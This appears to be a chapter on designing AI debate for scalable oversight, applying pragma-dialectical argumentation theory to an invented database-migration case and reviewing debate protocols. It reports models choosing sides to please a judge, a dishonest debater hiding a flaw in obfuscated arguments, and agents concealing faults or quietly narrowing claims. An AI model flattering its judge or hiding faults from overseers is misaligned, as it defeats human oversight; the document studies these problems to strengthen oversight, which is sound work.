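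Lumer's argument is the stronger one in this exchange for oversight, where the verdict has to be true. His objection weakens the idea that the debaters' agreement is enough to settle a starting point or a method of inference. If Alice and Bob both accept a test suite that never covered older computers, the judge still needs some way to question it. Most of the ten rules still hold despite the objection, and Lumer himself calls the theory's procedural rules a strong point.

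## Confrontation and opening stages: stating the disagreement and settling the terms

Before two AI systems argue, someone has to settle what they disagree about, who must defend what, and which facts and tests everyone will accept. The parties to a critical discussion settle these terms themselves in the confrontation and opening stages, but the designer of an oversight dialogue has to settle most of them, partly because debaters trying to win will each push for terms that favour them.

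Suppose a company is moving its customer database to a new system. The coding agent that wrote the migration script says the migration can run tonight without losing customer records. A second model, the reviewer, doubts this. The judge is the company's operations manager, who has to decide by 11 p.m. and cannot read the code.

### Stating the disagreement

Pragma-dialecticians classify a difference of opinion as either mixed or non-mixed, and as either single, if it concerns one proposition, or multiple, if it concerns more than one. The migration could lead to any of the four combinations.

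| Type of difference | Example | Who has to defend what |
|---|---|---|
| Single, non-mixed | The agent says the migration is safe tonight. The reviewer doubts it. | The agent defends its claim. |
| Single, mixed | The agent says the migration is safe tonight. The reviewer says it is not. | Each defends its own claim. |
| Multiple, non-mixed | The agent says the migration is safe and will finish by 3 a.m. The reviewer doubts both. | The agent defends both claims. |
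| Multiple, mixed | The agent says the migration is safe and will finish by 3 a.m. The reviewer denies both. | Each defends two claims. |

A debate between two candidate answers can be a multiple difference even when it looks like a single one. If the migration fails and one model blames a faulty disk while another blames the script, they have put forward two propositions, and both may be false. Experimenters avoid this problem by guaranteeing that exactly one answer is right. A manager investigating a real failure cannot assume this, so she needs to be able to reject both answers.

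A format can also keep the real disagreement from coming up. Hitchcock (2003), in a review of *Advances in Pragma-Dialectics*, describes Dale Hample's work on trials of the Inquisition, in which the accused and their attorneys could not challenge the claim of guilt. Hample uses the term "possible disagreement space" for what institutions and power leave open to dispute. A debate over two fixed answers is a far milder case, but it still gives a model no way to argue that the question is badly posed.

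A single, non-mixed difference helps oversight because the judge has only one claim to keep track of. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a similar arrangement, in which the judge sees a problem, a stronger model's proposed answer, and a critic's stance or argument, and has to decide whether the answer is correct. The drawback of a non-mixed difference, as Lumer pointed out, is that a party who only doubts a claim cannot present evidence against it. The designer can fix this by letting the reviewer add its own standpoint whenever it has such evidence. If the reviewer says that the script deletes duplicate accounts, it must then defend that claim.

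Whoever advances a standpoint should have to word it precisely. Evidence from human audiences suggests that precision makes a claim more persuasive, though a debater might fear the opposite. Hitchcock reports a meta-analysis by Daniel O'Keefe of 35 studies with 14,215 participants, in which arguments with explicit conclusions persuaded people more than arguments with unstated ones. More specific conclusions were also more persuasive than vaguer ones.

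### Assigned sides and real disagreements

Experimenters usually assign the sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), for example, one debater had to defend a true statement and the other a false one. Assigning sides guarantees that somebody defends the right answer, but a model may have to argue for something it would deny if asked directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied what difference this makes. They collected 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time. They put each question to four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times, then reworded it and asked again. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently and treated those answers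 as the models' beliefs, though they admit this is a relatively weak measure. A less capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, acted as judge.

Before some of the debates, Carro and colleagues told a model about a judge whose views conflicted with its own, then let it choose its side. One model that had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution, for example, was told that the judge was vindictive and inclined to vigilante justice. The models frequently switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched when told nothing about the judge. A designer who wants to find real disagreements should therefore ask the models for their answers before telling them anything about the judge.

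All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared most of the debaters' moral views, so a debater arguing for its own belief was usually arguing for the judge's as well. In debates where each model argued both sides, the judge's verdicts on a given question favoured the same side 84.5% of the time on average, whichever model argued for it. As Carro and colleagues say themselves, this suggests that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role.

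Another model, GPT-5-chat, then compared arguments that the same debater had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. So a judge cannot rely on the quality of the writing to spot a debater arguing against its own belief. Since the questions had no known right answers, the experiment cannot show whether assigned or chosen sides lead to more accurate verdicts.

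Under the freedom rule, neither party may stop the other from stating or doubting a standpoint. The rule binds only the parties, so a designer may still assign sides. A model that defends an answer it rejects doesn't break the rule either, because pragma-dialectics judges parties by their public commitments. But Carro and colleagues also told their debaters that they were not allowed to concede or abandon their stance, so a debater could question any claim except its own standpoint, which it may have most reason to doubt. An opponent who used a threat to impose the same restriction would clearly violate the freedom rule.

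The designer can avoid most of this problem by assigning only the role of doubter, since a model can test a claim even if it believes it. The other model can then choose which answer to defend, as in the "open debate" that Carro and colleagues credit to Kenton and colleagues, or decline to defend any. According to Hitchcock's summary of Leah Polcar's analysis of evasive answers, refusing to enter a discussion is not a fallacy, but refusing to support a position one has already declared is. Assigning a doubter also works when all the available models agree and a mistake they share would otherwise go unexamined.

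### Who must defend, and who goes first

In a non-mixed difference, the protagonist has the whole burden of proof. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, criticise a Mr Geertsma, who makes allegations and leaves it to others to prove him wrong. The coding agent would do much the same if it told the manager, "The script is in the repository, so anyone can check it." This would leave the checking to the manager, who cannot do it, even though the offer sounds open.

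A protagonist can also shift the burden of proof by answering "Why?" with "Why not?" The antagonist has only asked for a reason and has never claimed the opposite, so has nothing to defend. Hitchcock takes this example from Erik Krabbe, who uses it to show how the sequence of moves alone can reveal a fallacy.

In a mixed difference, "Why not?" can be a fair reply because both parties have something to defend, but it is then unclear who should start. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002) trace such a stand-off move by move in *A Pragmatic View Of The Burden Of Proof*. Suppose the reviewer claims that the migration will lose records and challenges the agent to defend the opposite claim. The agent refuses and challenges the reviewer to defend its own claim instead. The reviewer may refuse too, but it cannot return the challenge, because it made the first one. It can only propose that they discuss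 who should defend first.

To decide who should defend their standpoint first, van Eemeren and Houtlosser ask who has disturbed the "pragmatic status quo", the premises that both parties already accept and that define their relationship. In one of their dialogues, a speaker whose vase is broken tells the other, "You dropped it!" The accuser should start, because an accusation upsets what the other person took to be their shared view of the relationship. In another, a speaker mentions that Jan's train leaves at ten, and the listener disagrees. The listener should start, because people normally accept information of this kind. Both speakers in each dialogue must eventually defend their standpoints. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call the additional obligation to go first the "burden of initiative", a term they borrow from the philosopher Charles Hamblin.

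By this test the coding agent should start, since it proposes to change a database that works. If the company ran a similar migration every night, however, the agent's claim might count as ordinary information, and the reviewer would have to start. This makes the test a poor rule for oversight, because it protects routine claims even though the judge cannot check them. A designer can instead ask which party has better access to the evidence and which mistake would do more harm. Here both considerations place the burden on the agent, because it wrote the script and its error could destroy data.

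Other disputes have no status quo, as when two debaters give different answers to a question about a short story. *The allocation of the burden of proof in mixed disputes* (2010) finds that the traditional approach, based on Whately's legal idea of presumption, does not solve everyday disputes of this kind. The designer then needs an order that favours neither side.

Speaking order may affect who wins. Carro and colleagues ran 290 debates for each pair of models in which the debaters took turns, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half. However, the first speaker had chosen its side, often to suit the imaginary judge with contrary views, while the real judge had been told only to be objective. The second speaker got the remaining side, and may have won partly because the real judge already favoured that side.

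*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* cites this result as its reason for having both debaters write at the same time. Simultaneous writing removes the advantage of the last word, but it delays every reply by a round and leaves both final statements unanswered. It also works poorly for a non-mixed difference, because the agent cannot answer a doubt the reviewer has not yet expressed. A reasonable compromise would be to have the debaters take turns and then write simultaneous closing statements with no new arguments.

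### Agreeing on starting points

According to *On How To Get Beyond The Opening Stage*, the opening stage also includes an agreement to settle the matter by argument instead of by bids and offers. Language models could easily start bargaining. For example, the reviewer might offer to stop asking about backups if the agent accepts its definition of a lost record. The manager would have no reason to trust starting points that the models had traded for in this way.

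Definitions need particular care, because a debater can win with a convenient one. If a record restorable from a backup does not count as lost, the agent can defend its claim even if the script deletes half the database. The parties also need rules of evidence, because a model's statement that a test succeeded is only another assertion, whereas the manager can at least have someone check that statement against a log. They must also agree on a standard of proof, such as whether the agent must rule out every conceivable way of losing records or only those the reviewer raises. The first standard would make every migration impossible to defend, while the second depends heavily on the reviewer's skill.

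Arguers manoeuvre in this stage too. Hitchcock mentions a legitimate tactic in which the protagonist highlights the antagonist's most helpful concessions. The manager should therefore approve the list of starting points before the argument begins, and ask each model which items it would have worded differently.

### When the starting points are not shared

Sometimes the parties have too little common ground to begin. Philosophers call such cases deep disagreements, and Robert Fogelin drew attention to them in 1985. Baumtrog summarises Fogelin as saying that argument normally takes place among people who broadly share beliefs, preferences and procedures for resolving disagreements, and that it becomes impossible to the extent that these are missing. Some of Fogelin's critics reply that people can argue productively without shared beliefs about the topic if they share certain skills and follow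 certain procedures. Others point to facts that both parties can observe together.

Two models trained on similar text probably share most of their factual assumptions, so a gap between the models and the judge is more likely. Suppose the agent offers a formal proof that the script preserves every record. The reviewer accepts such proofs, but the manager cannot follow them and has no reason to treat them as decisive. All three can observe a trial run on a copy of the database, with the records counted before and after. The count is weaker evidence than a correct proof, since a record can survive with its contents scrambled, but the manager can judge it for herself.

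Joint observation does not help with a clash of values. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, imagine a dialogue about abortion in which a user ranks the right to life above the right to choose. The AI system asks why. If nobody can justify either ranking, the dialogue turns to evidence about the consequences of legalising or prohibiting abortion. That evidence will not persuade a user who thinks consequences are irrelevant to rights. Then an oversight dialogue can reach only a conditional verdict about what follows if one right takes priority. Many of Carro and colleagues' moral dilemmas would need the same treatment.

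A designer can look for deep disagreement in advance by asking each party what observation would make it give up its claim or its doubt. If the agent and the reviewer can't name a test that both would accept, further argument is unlikely to help. The manager then has to decide on other grounds, such as the consequences of waiting.

### Dispute or joint inquiry

The operations manager wants to know whether the migration is safe, but she has no opinion about it and so does not disagree with anybody. Blair (2006), in *Investigations And The Critical Discussion Model*, calls the attempt to answer this kind of question an epistemic investigation. Investigators collect arguments for and against a hypothesis, look for weaknesses in them, and repair or drop the ones that fail. They may also revise the hypothesis before deciding how well the evidence supports it.

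Blair argues that an investigation differs from a critical discussion. Every investigator argues on both sides, so nobody is consistently the protagonist or the antagonist. Investigators bring in whatever they find and then examine it, rather than settling in advance which premises are acceptable. They have no reason to manoeuvre strategically, because they have no opponent to persuade. In a critical discussion, whoever asserts something has the burden of proof and must defend it when challenged, whereas in an investigation an argument stands until somebody finds a fault in it. Otherwise every reason would need a further reason and the work would never end.

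Blair argues that an undecided person holds neither opinion, so he rejects the possible defence of pragma-dialectics that she is of two minds and therefore holding a critical discussion with herself. He does accept that the inner workings of an investigation can be analysed as a series of critical discussions, one for each hypothesis and each disputed argument.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think that dialogues between people and AI systems should generally be joint inquiries. Most formal work on argument between software agents concerns persuasion, which they consider too adversarial for reasoning together. In one of their examples, a travel assistant offers a user beach holidays in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she cites an Amnesty International report on labour practices in Dubai. The assistant plans the Miami trip and can consider her reason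 in future. Unlike in the persuasion dialogues they describe, participants in an inquiry can contribute to the same argument and attack their own arguments.

They want these dialogues to be sound and complete, which in the simplest case means that a dialogue establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from the participants' combined beliefs. They therefore assume that the participants are honest and make every relevant contribution the protocol permits. This assumption is reasonable for a holiday planner with nothing to hide, but not for oversight, where the manager needs protection in case the agent conceals a fault in its own work. An agent that knows about the fault can leave it out of a joint inquiry, whereas a reviewer with access to the code has a chance of finding it.

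The migration is better handled as a dispute inside an inquiry, where the manager investigates and the two models supply and test the arguments. She should still let the agent revise its claim, as an investigator would. If the agent replaces "tonight" with "tonight, if the website is offline", its original standpoint has failed and a new discussion begins, but the manager is closer to a good decision. A format that penalized the agent for this revision would encourage it to keep defending the worse plan.

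### The human as antagonist, judge or mediator

Because a critical discussion has two parties and the migration involves three, the designer has to decide whether the manager will argue against the agent, judge from outside, or mediate between the models.

If the manager is the antagonist, she questions the agent herself, without the reviewer, in an arrangement called consultancy. It is the only one of these arrangements in which the manager can resolve the difference in the pragma-dialectical sense by changing her mind, because the doubt is hers. However, she has to think of the right questions.

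Hitchcock discusses a study by Dale Brashers, Stephen Haas and Judith Neidig of people in a comparable position. Adults with HIV or AIDS described what they would say to get an experimental treatment from a reluctant doctor. By Hitchcock's count, only three of their eleven strategies addressed the imbalance between patient and doctor: establishing their own expertise, appealing to an agreement to work together, and asking the doctor for counter-arguments. The manager cannot become an expert by 11 p.m., but she can ask the agent for the best case against its own claim, although a dishonest agent would give her a weak one.

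As an outside judge, the manager leaves the questioning to the reviewer, which can read the script. She only has to compare objections with replies, which is easier than coming up with the objections herself. But her verdict settles the matter even if it is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that formal analyses of debate prove guarantees against dishonest debaters by defining the correct answer as whatever the human judges it to be. This makes sense for questions about what people want. But whether customer records are still intact in the morning does not depend on the manager's judgement, so these guarantees do not protect her from her own mistakes.

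As a mediator, the manager would help the models reach agreement themselves, so the models must be allowed to change sides, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Human mediation is a doubtful guide for this role. Scott Jacobs and Mark Aakhus, whose work Hitchcock reviews, found that American mediators typically ignore the parties' arguments and treat arguing as a sign of resistance. These mediators steer the parties towards a bargain, which can be a sensible way to end a quarrel about money, but the agent and the reviewer cannot settle by compromise whether the script deletes records.

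Roger Fisher and William Ury's "principled negotiation" is closer to what oversight needs, since the parties begin by agreeing on common principles and on what each side's interests are. Hitchcock compares this step to the opening stage. The manager could therefore mediate while the models agree on terms, then judge when they start to argue.

### The conditions that the rules take for granted

*Reconstructing Argumentative Discourse* (1993), by van Eemeren, Grootendorst, Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs, uses the term "higher-order conditions" for both the second-order conditions, which concern the parties' attitudes and abilities, and the third-order conditions, which concern their social situation. The table applies them to a debater that knows more than its judge and that developers have trained to win.

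| Condition | Does the AI debater meet it? | What the designer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order: wants to resolve the disagreement, not merely to end it | No, because its training rewards a favourable verdict | Base some of the reward on what later turns out to be true |
| Second-order: accepts that the other side may be right | Possibly, but its instructions may forbid it to say so | Permit it to retract and to revise its claim |
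| Second-order: has no interest in who wins | No, and the agent may also earn a reward for finishing the migration | Separate that reward from the verdict |
| Second-order: can express views, listen, and change them under criticism | Largely, and often better than the judge can | Require evidence that the judge can check |
| Third-order: is free to speak its mind | Only within its assigned side | Let it choose a side or decline |
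| Third-order: no party has authority over another | No, since the judge decides the outcome and the debater has an expert's authority | Hide the judge's opinions, and give a second model equal access to the evidence |
| Third-order: has the same time as the others | Formally, but it can read thousands of lines of code while the judge reads a page | Let the judge stop the clock |

A second debater does little about the attitudes, since both are trying to win, but it does reduce the gap in ability. How much it does so depends on the judge, who still has to recognise the flaws that an equally capable opponent can find in an argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap between overseer and overseen. The success rate fell in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

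Because their authority is unequal, the manager may defer to a fluent expert, and the expert may tell her what she wants to hear, as Carro and colleagues' models did when they picked a side to suit the judge. As a simple precaution against the second problem, the experimenters in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate* recorded the judges' prior beliefs but did not tell the debaters what they were.

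The rules still apply to AI debaters that fail some of the conditions. No real discussion meets all the conditions, so rules that required all of them would never apply to anyone. A straw man also misrepresents the opponent's position whatever the speaker's motives are. Hitchcock reports a more practical response from Jackson, who compares an existing practice with the ideal model, identifies features that a designer could change, changes them, and examines what happens.

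Her results in teaching show why the last step is necessary. Classrooms fail to meet several of the conditions, because teachers have authority and students fear losing face. Jackson describes three computer-based designs meant to encourage argument among students. In one, Virtual Peer, students answered a physics problem and then saw an argument for a different answer. They were as likely to switch from a right answer to a wrong one as the other way round, so the disagreement the design created brought them no closer to the truth.

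### Terms for the migration

In the invented case, the agent chooses the standpoint "The migration can run tonight without losing any customer records" before it learns anything about the manager. The designer assigns the reviewer to doubt this, so the difference of opinion begins as single and non-mixed. The reviewer may add standpoints but must defend any it adds.

The agent has the burden of proof and speaks first. By 11 p.m. it must answer every specific way of losing records that the reviewer has raised, using evidence the manager can check. If it fails, the migration waits a week. The delay would mean only that the agent has not shown the script to be safe.

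With the manager mediating, the two models accept five starting points.

1. The migration will run from 1 a.m. to about 3 a.m., and customers will be able to change their details on the website during that time.
2. A record is lost if it is missing from the new database afterwards, or if its contents have changed in a way that the migration plan does not mention. A record that somebody could restore from a backup still counts as lost.
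3. Losing even one record would be worse than waiting a week.
4. Both models may cite the script, the system logs and test results, but a test result counts only if the log is attached.
5. If the models disagree about what the script does, the company's test server will run it on a copy of the database, and the result will settle the point.

The fifth starting point could mislead all three of them. If the copy is several months old, the script might work on it and still fail on the current database, and the models may have accepted the copy without checking its age. This is a practical case of Lumer's objection, because the models' agreement to use the copy doesn't make it a good test. The manager therefore needs the power to suspend the argument and reopen a starting point that both models accept, which the ideal model does not provide. She can use this power without understanding the script,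 for example by asking the database administrator when the copy was made.

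## Argumentation stage: attack, defence and critical questions

The coding agent begins its defence of tonight's migration with an analogy: "The same script worked on the test copy." This is a good reason only if the live database resembles the copy, which the agent has not said.

### How a reason supports a standpoint

Van Eemeren and Garssen (2019), in *Argument schemes*, call the link between a reason and a standpoint the bridging premise. Here it is "the live database is comparable to the test copy". An argument scheme is the general pattern behind such a link, in this case reasoning from one thing to a similar one. Ideally, the parties agree in the opening stage which schemes to allow and how to test them.

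The moves follow the same order for every scheme. The protagonist gives a reason, the antagonist asks a critical question (a standard question that tests whether the protagonist has used the scheme correctly), and the protagonist answers. The antagonist can doubt the answer too, so the answer may need its own supporting argument. For example, if the agent says that the copy is comparable because the database administrator thinks so, it has added an argument from authority, and the reviewer can ask what the administrator checked. The chain ends when it reaches a starting point that both parties accept. Van Eemeren and Garssen do not consider this stopping point arbitrary, because the parties chose it together.

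The agent must defend both the content of its reason (that the script worked on the copy) and its force (that this result is evidence about tonight). The reviewer defeats the argument by successfully attacking either one.

Arguments like these make a standpoint acceptable without proving it. Van Eemeren and Garssen point out that people don't need to argue about a claim they can check immediately. But nobody can observe tonight's migration yet, so the agent has to argue from what people can observe now.

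### Three types of argument

Pragma-dialecticians sort argument schemes into three types, according to how the reason is supposed to support the standpoint.

| Type | How the reason relates to the standpoint | Example | Basic critical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic | One is a sign of the other | "The script is careful work, because it logs every change it makes." | Is logging every change really a sign of careful work? |
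| Comparison | One resembles the other | "The script will work tonight, because it worked on the test copy." | Is the live database really comparable to the copy? |
| Causal | One leads to the other | "No record will be lost, because the script locks each record while copying it." | Does locking a record really prevent its loss? |

Each type has subtypes with further questions. An appeal to authority, for instance, is symptomatic, because it treats an expert's opinion as a sign that something is true. Van Eemeren and Garssen work through one causal subtype in detail, pragmatic argumentation, which recommends an action because of its desirable result. Suppose the agent says, "We should migrate tonight, because the website will be faster tomorrow." Their six critical questions then become:

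- Will migrating tonight really make the website faster tomorrow?
- Should the company always do what makes the website faster?
- Is a faster website desirable?
- Would some other result be even more desirable?
- Does migrating have undesirable side effects that the company cannot avoid?
- Could the company get a faster website more easily or cheaply in another way?

The question about side effects takes the manager straight back to the lost records, which the agent's argument did not mention.

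Whether an answer is satisfactory depends on what the parties agreed earlier. In van Eemeren and Garssen's example, a Scrabble player defends a word by saying that it is in the dictionary. This argument is sound if the players agreed to go by a dictionary, fallacious if they agreed on the *Concise Oxford* and the player is citing *Webster's*, and irrelevant if they agreed to allow only words that everyone at the table knows. Similarly, "the script worked" supports the agent's case only if "worked" means that no record was lost under the definition both models accepted.

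### Walton's longer list

The best-known alternative is the 2008 catalogue by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. According to *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing the commitments of AI agents, it contains about sixty schemes, each with its own critical questions. The pragma-dialectical list is shorter partly because van Eemeren and Garssen accept a new subtype only if it has its own justifying principle and set of questions. *The Nature Of Symptomatic Argumentation* (1998) compared the three pragma-dialectical types with other classifications and found that most schemes in the others were variants or subtypes of these three, although the symptomatic type had no full counterpart. The shorter list has also been developed less. The philosopher Kollárik reports that van Eemeren and Garssen themselves concluded in 2020 that pragma-dialectical research on schemes had not advanced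 significantly since the 1970s.

The two lists often lead to similar questions. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, apply Walton's scheme of practical reasoning to the argument that the government should raise the minimum wage because this would make the economy fairer. The resulting questions cover conflicting goals, alternative means, consequences and practical feasibility. All but the last have close equivalents among the six questions for pragmatic argumentation. The longer list is more useful for kinds of argument that the Amsterdam typology names without working out their questions.

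*TRACE* measures how well an argument holds up partly by the share of applicable critical questions that the arguer has answered. This share takes little computation, but a debater could answer nine easy questions, avoid the decisive one, and still score 90%. *TRACE* therefore uses the questions as a first screen before more formal tests.

### Language models as questioners

A manager who cannot read code will struggle to turn a general critical question into one about this script, so she may want a model to do it. Calvo Figueras and Agerri tested two models from 2023, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, on 21 passages from American presidential debates and the BBC programme *Moral Maze*. The models produced 495 questions, of which the researchers rejected 187 as irrelevant, mostly because they were too general, introduced new topics, or criticised claims that the speaker did not hold (a straw man).

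The researchers then asked whether an answer to each remaining question could make the argument less acceptable. Only 137 distinct questions passed, or 28% of the original 495. This figure probably understates the models' ability, because the researchers could not validate relevant questions about arguments that nobody had annotated. Today's models are also far stronger.

Only about a quarter of the useful questions matched one from Walton's templates, and 16% were requests for a definition, which none of his templates include. For the migration, "What do you mean by 'worked'?" may be the most valuable question. This is a reason to let the reviewer ask questions that aren't on a fixed list.

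*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), the winning entry in a competition to generate critical questions, combined both approaches. A model was first given the relevant schemes and question templates and generated many questions. A model prompted to act as a "very strict critical and sceptical judge" then chose the best three. This selection saves the judge's time, but in oversight it could discard the one question that would have exposed a hidden fault.

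### How well models defend their own arguments

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested whether models can answer critical questions about their own verdicts. They took their schemes from Walton and their standards from the philosopher Trudy Govier, not from pragma-dialectics. Govier holds that the premises of a good argument are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient grounds for it. For her, a premise is acceptable if it is reasonable to believe, whereas in pragma-dialectics the test is whether the other party accepts it. Her standard therefore avoids Lumer's objection to relying on agreement.

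The researchers gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas that have no clearly right answer. The test had four phases.

1. The model gave a verdict in its own words. The researchers separated the reasoning it had produced beforehand from the justification it presented to the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argument scheme in each of these two texts and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. It chose from thirteen of Walton's schemes, with about 45 more in reserve.
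3. The original model answered the questions about each text.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately judged the answers.

The judges marked each of Govier's criteria as unmet, partly met or fully met, first for each answer and then for the defence as a whole. They also rated how firmly the model kept to its position, but this did not count towards its score. The researchers could not score GPT-5.4's reasoning, which its provider encrypts, and they lost a few assessments to refusals and formatting errors. That left 6,778 assessments, each by one judge of one defence.

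The two judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed at least one criterion, and human reviewers settled the rest. The agreement is high partly because failures were rare. Only 18.2% of cases contained one, so two judges who failed defences at random at that rate would still agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed more often on the two models that failed most, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (29% of cases) and Llama 3.3 (30%).

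Fewer than 0.5% of each model's defences failed on relevance. Most failures concerned whether the reasons were sufficient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on some criterion in 54.8% of its cells and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while the other seven models ranged from 1.0% to 12.8%. Llama's result is partly an artefact, because the model often did not follow the required answer format and the judges then scored the wrong text.

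Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but hedged more. Words such as "might" and "perhaps" appeared about 13 times per thousand words in defences with poor grounds and 9 times in the others. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cells. Much more often, a model that was questioned narrowed its claim without withdrawing it. Henselmans and colleagues could not tell whether a given qualification was evasive or justified. In the migration, an agent that begins with "no records will be lost" and ends with "records should generally be preserved" has given up its standpoint without admitting it. A record of its commitments would help the manager notice the change.

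The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their later justifications on every measure except the relevance of individual answers, where both scored near the maximum. The differences were 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and may come partly from the set-up, because models could see both texts when defending their reasoning but only the justification when defending that. For Claude and Gemini, the "reasoning" was a summary from the provider.

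Each model also used a different scheme in its justification than in its reasoning for at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning texts and 16% of the justifications. Critical questions that fit the justification may therefore miss the considerations that led to the verdict. But some of these differences could be labelling errors, because one model classified all the texts.

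That model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote the questions, judged the answers and was itself one of the nine models under test. This does not seem to explain its poor result, since GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences insufficient at essentially the same rate as Claude did. GPT-5.4 also judged itself, and it had the highest average score. A more serious limitation for oversight is that the dilemmas have no known answers, so the experiment cannot show that a well-defended verdict is more likely to be true. The models also faced only one round of questions, and nobody challenged their answers.

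### Arguments too long to check

Further rounds would help only if the questioner could find the flaw. In Irving and colleagues' example about counting primes, Bob could always say which half of Alice's count was wrong, because the example assumed perfect players. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a realistic Bob cannot find the flaw.

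Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a quick test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it does not contain a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to factor the number to say which, and that is infeasible if the number is large enough. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim, and Alice will win.

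Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a flaw that neither debater can find, even though both may know it is there. The problem appeared in earlier experiments in which people debated physics questions. Judges struggle to detect it because a long, honest argument can look the same. In both cases, one debater says that there must be a mistake somewhere, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct.

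One remedy is to make Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person can judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be too long to produce even when the AI's own computation is short.

### Debate protocols with guarantees

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is prover-estimator debate, in which Alice is the prover and Bob, the estimator, can express uncertainty instead of having to locate the flaw.

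1. Alice says whether a claim is true, and Bob estimates the probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
4. If these new estimates imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points in proportion to the difference, provided she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses points. Bob's score is always the negative of hers.
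5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat the process. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

With the ten ranges, Bob can say that exactly one claim is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, which is consistent with his certainty that the number is not prime. Alice does not know where the factor is either, so she will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it will be only 10 percentage points too low. If she divides that range into ten in the same way, his error falls to about one point, so she gains very little from hiding the flaw.

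A dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice by insisting that one of her ten true claims is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee success only for stable arguments. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A lower ρ means the conclusion depends less on any one subclaim. For example, ρ is 10 when all ten subclaims must be true, but 4 when the conclusion needs only a majority of studies and two-thirds support it.

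If Alice is honest, has a stable argument and knows the answer to every subclaim, she can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) after d levels of subclaims, whatever Bob does. If she is dishonest, some Bob with moderately more computing power can keep her expected score down to roughly that score times the share of questions she answers correctly. She therefore does best on average by telling the truth. The protocol rejects true claims that have no stable argument because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

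These results hold on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists but uses the right answers to construct him, so training would have to find him some other way. An earlier preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem incorrect, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues fixed this in the July 2026 version.

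*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but she also states which of them are true. Bob can either show that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random to examine further.

Suppose a conclusion is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Even if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of finding a mistake. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the conclusion, one mistake would overturn it, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%. He would then object that her argument is too sensitive.

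To apply this idea to any rule for combining subclaims, the protocol gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ. Every set of subclaims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ, also called the fractional block sensitivity. Bob picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ, which gives him at least a 1/ρ chance of choosing a false one. In the example, each of Alice's 66 papers has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or just under 4.

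Over d levels, Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch a false claim 99% of the time. With 99 subclaims at each step, checking every claim at the bottom of the tree would take about 970,000 checks.

This guarantee holds for each question individually. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this type can work with substantially fewer than ρ^d human judgements if it can only ask the human questions and receive answers. An honest Alice must still find an argument that is not too sensitive and know the answers to all its subclaims, and the human must judge the final subclaim correctly.

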